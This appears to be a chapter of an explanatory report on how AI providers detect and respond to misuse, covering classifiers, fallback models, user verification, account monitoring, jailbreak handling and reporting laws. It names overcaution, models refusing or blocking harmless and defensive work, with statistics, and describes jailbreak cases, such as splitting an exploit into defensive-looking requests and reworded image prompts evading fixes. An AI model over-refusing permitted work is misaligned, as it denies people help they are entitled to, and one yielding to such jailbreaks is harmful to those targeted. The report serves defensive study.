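Trajectory Labs' partial successes show the limit of what a classifier can stop without blocking ordinary work. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as fixes and tests to verify them. Anthropic's policy allows these requests. In four sessions, they eventually got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the most dangerous steps. Anthropic could have stopped them at the first request only by also blocking people who were repairing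 software.

A classifier that only sends conversations to reviewers can be less precise than one that blocks them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. Claude reports what kind of harm the conversation may involve, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both classifiers may have missed the same harmful conversations. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, because it would cause 25 million wrong blocks a day in the invented service.

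### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with the widest safety margin it had used. When a classifier flagged a request about computer security, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the service passed the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. According to the launch page, this affected under 5% of sessions.

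This average is a poor guide to any particular user's experience. Someone who writes marketing copy might never see a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one almost every time, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic estimated that holding the model back until the classifiers improved would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. A session can also contain many messages, so the figure is not a share of messages or a false-positive rate.

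Complaints began at once. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after its withdrawal, it had an extra classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Many users thought the model itself had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was redirecting the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

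In August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students did.

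Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by that much. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* used the figure for the drop in how often the classifier fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives the number of fallbacks before or after, so there could still be many. For example, an 85% drop from a million a day would leave 150,000.

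Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic announced that its cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", but part of the drop came from a change of policy. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which it did not allow Fable 5 to do, so Fable 5's classifier was working as intended when it blocked such requests. Anthropic states the figure more carefully elsewhere in the announcement, where it says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The classifier also improved at tasks that Anthropic had always meant to allow, such as repairing known flaws and responding to attacks.

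Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking, so its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. They also continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. Security researchers who study other companies' products have a legitimate reason to examine compiled programs, but their blocked queries would still go to a weaker model.

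Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so comparing the two shows how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance on harmless work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. paddo points out that Fable lost these 5.1 percentage points to cyber safeguards on tasks that had nothing to do with attacks. In another test, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmless requests on sensitive subjects through its programming interface, and the model refused none of them. But Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers, so it measures how often the model itself refuses, not what users experience. A buyer who wants to know how often a product refuses harmless requests should ask whether every safeguard was on during the test.

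Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public model and expanded programs for organizations to apply for Mythos 5.2. The 85% and 60% figures come from earlier versions, so they can't be taken as Fable 5.2's error rates.

### What to do after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged query is to refuse it. This denies any help to attackers, but also to the people the classifier flagged by mistake, who outnumber the attackers 101 to one in the first example.

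The model can instead answer the safe part of a question, for example by withholding a fatal dose but explaining the signs of an overdose. It can be hard to decide where the safe part ends. In tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5. Most of the gap involved illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as failures even when the answers discouraged drug use, though a public health worker might have counted some as successes. The instructions Anthropic adds on its own website raised Fable 5.1's score to 99.5%, but a deployer that uses the programming interface has to write its own instructions.

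A wrong block does much less harm if the provider passes the query to a weaker model, because the harmless user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. The provider can therefore block more borderline queries. If a wrong block costs a user $0.10 instead of $1, the 101 wrong blocks in the earlier example cost about $10 instead of $101, which is still too much to prevent a $5 fraud. Not every product can switch models, and in some of Anthropic's benchmark runs, a blocked task scored zero.

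A fallback is only as safe as the model that receives the query. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests and Opus 4.8 answered instead. This is reassuring only if Opus 4.8's abilities are acceptable and its safeguards hold. paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. A team should therefore test attacks against the whole system, including the fallback model, and should not count a fallback as a successful defence until it has read the answer.

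An attacker can also tell from a fallback that a classifier fired. Anthropic allows for this in its own testing, where an automated attacker is notified each time it is blocked. The attacker can make 400 calls to the model and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Under those conditions, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks about as well as Fable 5.

### Asking who the user is

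A provider can also ask for proof of identity and give verified professionals fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with Opus and Sonnet models that have looser cyber safeguards for defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives researchers a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to professional biology. All other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay in place.

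Verifying users lets the provider know who is asking, which neither the classifier nor the model can establish from the text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it cannot check, so the provider has to check them outside the conversation.

The drawback is that many honest people cannot join. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organizations. A hospital in Nairobi, a graduate student or an unpaid volunteer who maintains free software may have as good a reason to use it as a large company, but fewer documents to prove it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to widen the cyber program and announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Verifying who opened an account also doesn't establish who is using it now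 or what they intend. Criminals already steal API keys, and one with looser safeguards would be especially valuable to them.

Some facts about users are hard to check. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Providers may also need to know users' ages. Anthropic restricts Claude.ai to adults, but a service that admits teenagers might want to estimate users' ages from how they write and apply stricter rules to those who seem young. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the service correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. Two-thirds of the flags are correct, compared with 1% in the first example, because young users are not rare. The service can then ask only the flagged users for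 proof of age. This affects 45 adults instead of 900, but those 45 have to hand over an identity document because of a wrong guess, and ten teenagers still get the adult version.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that Anthropic applied without telling the user. If a classifier detected work on developing advanced AI, such as building the systems that train large models, the service would weaken Fable 5's answers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

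Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the arrangement appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead. This objection also applies to a visible restriction.

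One advantage of a hidden safeguard is that an adaptive attacker who receives a plausible but useless answer may not realize that anything went wrong. But a harmless user doesn't realize it either. A programmer who could have rephrased the question, used another model or complained after seeing a fallback notice may instead build on a quietly weakened answer. In the invented service, 0.03% of traffic would be 750,000 such answers a day. The provider also loses the complaints that would have revealed its mistakes, so its false-positive rate could rise unnoticed.

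The day after the launch, Anthropic reversed the decision and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A provider can tell users that a classifier intervened, and roughly why, without publishing the threshold or the features that triggered it.

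### The case against blocking so much

Critics of over-blocking can point to harm as well as inconvenience. In computer security, the people a filter stops are often the ones who protect everyone else. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the security publication CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8. These were early tests by one expert, but they fit Anthropic's later admission that it had been blocking too much defensive work. If such blocks delay the repair of a serious flaw, the safeguard causes some of the harm it was meant to prevent. In medicine, blocks can likewise delay treatment and lead to deaths that don't appear in any log.

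*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) measured the side effects of 11 published defences on six small open-weight models. The researchers sent the models unsafe questions, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones that contain alarming words. They also gave some of the models exams in mathematics, health and law, and counted the extra text that each defence had to process.

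The defence that blocks the most unsafe questions can make a product useless, so blocking alone is a poor basis for choosing one. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request's intent before answering, blocked the most. On the Mistral model, it cut the share of unsafe questions that got through from 28% to 1%. But it also made the model refuse 68% of ordinary harmless questions, up from 2%, and reduced the share of school mathematics problems it solved from 55% to 1%.

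Safeguards can also affect some subjects much more than others. LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks answers, left the Llama model's mathematics scores almost unchanged but lowered its health score from 53% to 15% and its law score from 31% to 9%. Another safeguard, SmoothLLM, runs several altered copies of each query, and it increased Llama's response time and energy use by more than 400%.

The researchers suggest simple rules as the safest default for a general-purpose assistant, but their example, a filter that rejects statistically unusual text, is a poor choice by their own figures. The filter hardly affected exam scores or running costs, but it caused the models to refuse 43 to 45% of ordinary harmless questions. For most models, it reduced the share of unsafe questions that got through by one percentage point or less.

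These models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones behind public services, and none of the 11 defences is a production classifier like Fable 5's, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. The method is still worth copying. Before switching on a new filter, a team can run it on a day of ordinary traffic without blocking anything, have people read a sample of the messages it would have blocked, and count the results separately for groups such as nurses, programmers and students. Separate counts matter because a filter that blocks 0.1% of all messages may look harmless even if half of the blocked messages come from hospitals.

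## Watching accounts and responding when safeguards fail

Any filter loose enough to keep a service usable will let some harmful queries through. A provider that hosts its own model can still act afterward, because every query runs on systems it controls. It can keep logs, connect queries sent weeks apart or from different accounts, ban users, and change the safeguards for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 within hours of a government order in June 2026.

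The publisher of an open-weight model can't do any of this for the copies that other people run, because it doesn't see their queries and has no accounts to close. If somebody finds a jailbreak, the publisher can release a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the old one. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own service, but anyone it bans can download the model and run it themselves.

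### What a provider can learn from its logs

ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned from those reports that Chinese law enforcement had apparently gone ahead with the operation without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

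OpenAI would have learned much less from the refused request alone. Editing a status report is an ordinary task, and this one was informative only because OpenAI could read it alongside the refused request. But the refusal did not stop the operation, and OpenAI could see only what the user had typed or pasted into ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then read the surrounding messages and look at the user's behavior over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

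To find those other accounts, a provider can compare payment cards, devices and network addresses. All of these can produce false matches, since a family may share a card and thousands of students may share a university's network. A match is therefore a better reason to review an account than to close it.

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. That total can include bans for breaches unrelated to harmful queries, such as use from an unsupported region. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were mistakes, because the 0.4% leaves out wrongly banned users who did not appeal, and the 11% covers only users who appealed, who probably have a better case than most. A provider could measure its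 error rate by having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of bans.

### New accounts, deleted data and privacy

A new account has no history for a provider to check. The provider can instead limit what new users may do, for example by withholding the riskiest tools for the first few weeks. This slows down people who return after a ban, but it also inconveniences every honest new user.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep their queries after answering them. A hospital or law firm can have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still check each query as it arrives, but if the provider learns of a jailbreak in August, it cannot search those customers' July traffic for earlier uses. An attacker who steals one of these customers' API keys is also protected from later searches. The provider could ask these customers to keep their own logs, or,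 if the contract allows, it could keep only the classifier's scores.

Keeping all user records forever would create other risks, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a thief, a curious employee or a government could misuse the records. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for user content, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests.

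The retention period also determines what kinds of misuse a provider can find. Suppose it deletes logs after 30 days, and someone splits a harmful project into 12 questions and asks one a week. An investigator would never see more than five of them together. Keeping the logs for three months would reveal nearly all of the project, but the provider would also hold everyone else's conversations for three times as long.

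### The order of work after someone reports a jailbreak

The team first has to confirm that the jailbreak works by running it many times on the live product with every safeguard on, because a jailbreak that fails a few times may still work. In July 2026 the AI security company Mindgard showed that a simple prompt could make Grok produce sexual and violent images. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested the prompt, and that Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. If a jailbreak works on 5% of tries, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. The team should also preserve the relevant logs at this stage, before routine deletion removes them.

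Next, the team scores the jailbreak's severity to decide how quickly to act. The first score rests on partial evidence, and the team can revise it later. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic has said it will start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

The provider first contains the failure, then works on a proper fix. It can block the known wording, lower a classifier's threshold, switch off a tool, send the whole subject to a weaker model or withdraw the product. These measures are quick but affect many harmless users, so each one needs an owner and a review date. A deployer can't retrain the provider's model, but it can turn off the affected feature in its own product.

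The team then retrains the safeguards. It should write many variations of the jailbreak, train on some and test on the rest, because testing only the original prompt would show only whether that prompt is blocked. It also needs to run the retrained safeguards on ordinary traffic to count the extra false positives.

To check for past use, the team finds out who used the jailbreak before the fix and what answers they got. A search for the exact wording will miss people who changed it, so the team can also run the retrained classifier over the saved logs. The team can close the case if only the person who reported the jailbreak used it. But if 30 accounts used it and one obtained most of a weapon design, the team has to investigate that account urgently, because its user still has the answers after the fix.

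Finally, the provider notifies the person who reported the problem, deployers whose products were exposed, and other providers whose models may have the same weakness. Government agencies may also need to know. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. If the harm has an identifiable victim, such as someone whose face appears in an abusive image, the provider should consider telling that person.

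In a serious case, several people should do these jobs at the same time. Nobody should wait for an exact severity score before switching off a tool that someone is using to attack a bank.

### Bug bounties and the ChatGPT image report

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI (2025) has used public bounties to find cybersecurity vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

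A person who finds a jailbreak could post it for credit or sell it instead of reporting it to the provider, so the size of the reward and the speed of the reply both matter. The provider also has to exempt approved testers from its ordinary account rules, or its monitoring may ban the people it has invited to attack the service.

Mindgard's earlier work on ChatGPT shows what can go wrong after a report arrives. In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard had made ChatGPT produce sexual and graphically violent images. Its researchers had slightly changed a widely used prompt that was meant to be funny, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The images included sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts*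 (2026).

Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May. It told the BBC that it first received an automated reply and later easily got around an attempt to block the prompt, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*. OpenAI then announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but the researchers said that small changes could still produce disturbing images. OpenAI also said it had fixed an earlier flaw that let users make nude deepfakes of real people, but the researchers found another way to make them.

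Mindgard is a security company with an interest in finding flaws, and the news reports give no success rates. The reports are good evidence that the first fix was too narrow, but they don't show how often ChatGPT would produce such images. The most worrying detail may be that the original prompt was already popular. Some users could have made the same small change by accident or out of curiosity, so searching for past uses of the altered prompt could matter as much as the fix.

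The jailbreak that worked on Grok in July was the one Mindgard had used on ChatGPT, so a warning from one provider to the other could have helped. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that researchers had found a fairly consistent way past the filters on newer OpenAI and Google image models. Each new model needs testing against old attacks as well as new ones.

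### Claude Fable 5 from June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported getting the model to find several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them.

On June 12, Anthropic received a US order to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign-born employees and was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone.

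The government cited national security for the order but gave little public explanation. Anthropic said the order did not specify the concerns, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Chow reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards, while Anthropic attributed the order to the Amazon report.

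The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards, and three days after the release officials had evidence that someone had bypassed some of them. They could not yet know how much more the method would unlock. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, unlike an attack.

Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It called the shutdown order a "misunderstanding". Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to vet advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary, so a company reading the executive order would not have expected a compulsory shutdown the following week.

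The June 12 order was also poorly matched to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using the model while blocking a Canadian hospital's security team. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone, both lost access, but other companies' models remained available.

Anthropic then tested whether those models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside its safety margin. The comparison covers only the reported outputs, so it does not show what a skilled attacker could have obtained with the same technique and more time.

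Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of tries got through, independently of each other, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. An account that sends dozens of blocked requests about exploits should also attract attention, so monitoring can make up for some of the classifier's failures. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the Amazon report, so a different technique would need its own test.

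According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown looks harder to justify, although the government reached this view only after the tests.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day.

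Anthropic describes most of the steps in a good response but does not mention searching for other people who had used the technique. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so such a search would have been small.

### When the law requires a report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

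| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
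| Who receives ordinary reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public summaries | Yearly from 2027, with identifying details removed | Yearly from 2028, with identifying details removed |

A jailbreak alone does not count as an incident under either law. Both use the same four-part definition, which New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out:

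- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

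The second part is the closest to a jailbreak, but it requires actual harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

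Suppose 1,000 people use a universal jailbreak to get expert instructions for a biological weapon, but nobody has yet harmed anyone. On a plain reading, the developer would not have to report this. The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 and the ChatGPT images would not have to be reported either.

A narrow definition keeps regulators from receiving thousands of reports about minor jailbreaks, but the first compulsory report of a dangerous jailbreak may arrive after people have died. A provider that wants to give earlier warning could promise in its published safety framework to report the most severe jailbreaks. New York can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which would give the developer some reason to keep that promise.

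Most deployers have no duty to report under these laws, because they have not trained a model of that size. They should agree with their provider on how quickly each will tell the other about a problem.

### When to tell the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

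O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

Some employees apparently disagreed. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, some saw warning signs, and management decided against a referral. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company's review team recommended telling the police and its leaders refused. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s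 chat history* that no court has tested these allegations. The conversations are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public. A ban is therefore a poor substitute for a referral, because it shows the user that the provider has noticed, and if the user comes back undetected, the provider can't link the new account to the earlier messages.

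OpenAI has since dropped its requirement that a user discuss a target, a method and a time before it will contact the police, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

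According to the letter, written on February 26, OpenAI made some of these changes "several months" earlier, so they may have been in place before the shooting. If so, rechecking old bans under the new criteria could have led OpenAI to refer the account in time. Whenever a provider lowers its referral threshold, it should reopen the serious cases that narrowly missed the old one.

OpenAI still looks for an "imminent and credible" risk. Requiring imminence is a problem because the attack came eight months after the ban, and even someone who foresaw it in June 2025 would not have called it imminent in the ordinary sense. A provider could instead ask whether the threat is credible and whether the police could usefully act on it. That test would cover more dangerous people, but also more people who are angry, ill or writing fiction.

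Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes could flag far more harmless users than attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has a billion users, and 200 of them will discuss an attack this year and then attempt it. A classifier flags 180 of the 200, along with one in 100,000 of the other users, which is about 10,000 people. If the provider reported everyone flagged, fewer than 2% of its reports would be about real attackers. If human reviewers first dismissed 95% of the flagged harmless users (9,500 people) and 10% of the flagged attackers (18 people), the police would receive 662 reports, of which 162, or about a quarter, would be about real attackers.

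Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable", according to Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Geist (2026) raised a broader privacy objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. A conversation with a chatbot is closer to a private message or web search than to a public post. Canada's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and generally did not require companies to search for harmful content. Critics of a still earlier proposal had warned that quick, compulsory reporting would encourage companies to over-report and to watch lawful speech. Geist would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

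This is a strong argument against compulsory monitoring, but it would not have settled OpenAI's decision in 2025, because OpenAI was already monitoring and its staff had already read the messages. Telling the police about one account intrudes on privacy much less than searching a billion accounts.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. British Columbia had asked for a duty to report violent content to the police, but the bill does not contain one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The federal government told the province that it wanted guidelines on reporting instead.

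Compulsory reporting works better for child sexual abuse images than for threats because it usually requires less judgment. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, 84% came from matching images against a database of known ones. No comparable database exists for threats. OpenAI also publishes the number of child-safety reports it makes, 126,597 in the same period, but its transparency page doesn't show how often it contacted the police about possible violence. People outside the company therefore can't tell how much effect the new criteria have had.

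A provider can prepare for these decisions by choosing who has the final say, letting reviewers appeal if a manager overrules them, and requiring written reasons whether or not it refers a user to the police. It should decide separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer them, and keep the evidence after closing the account. Reviewers also need to check that the account holder wrote the messages, because a threat typed into a stolen account could send armed police to the owner's home.
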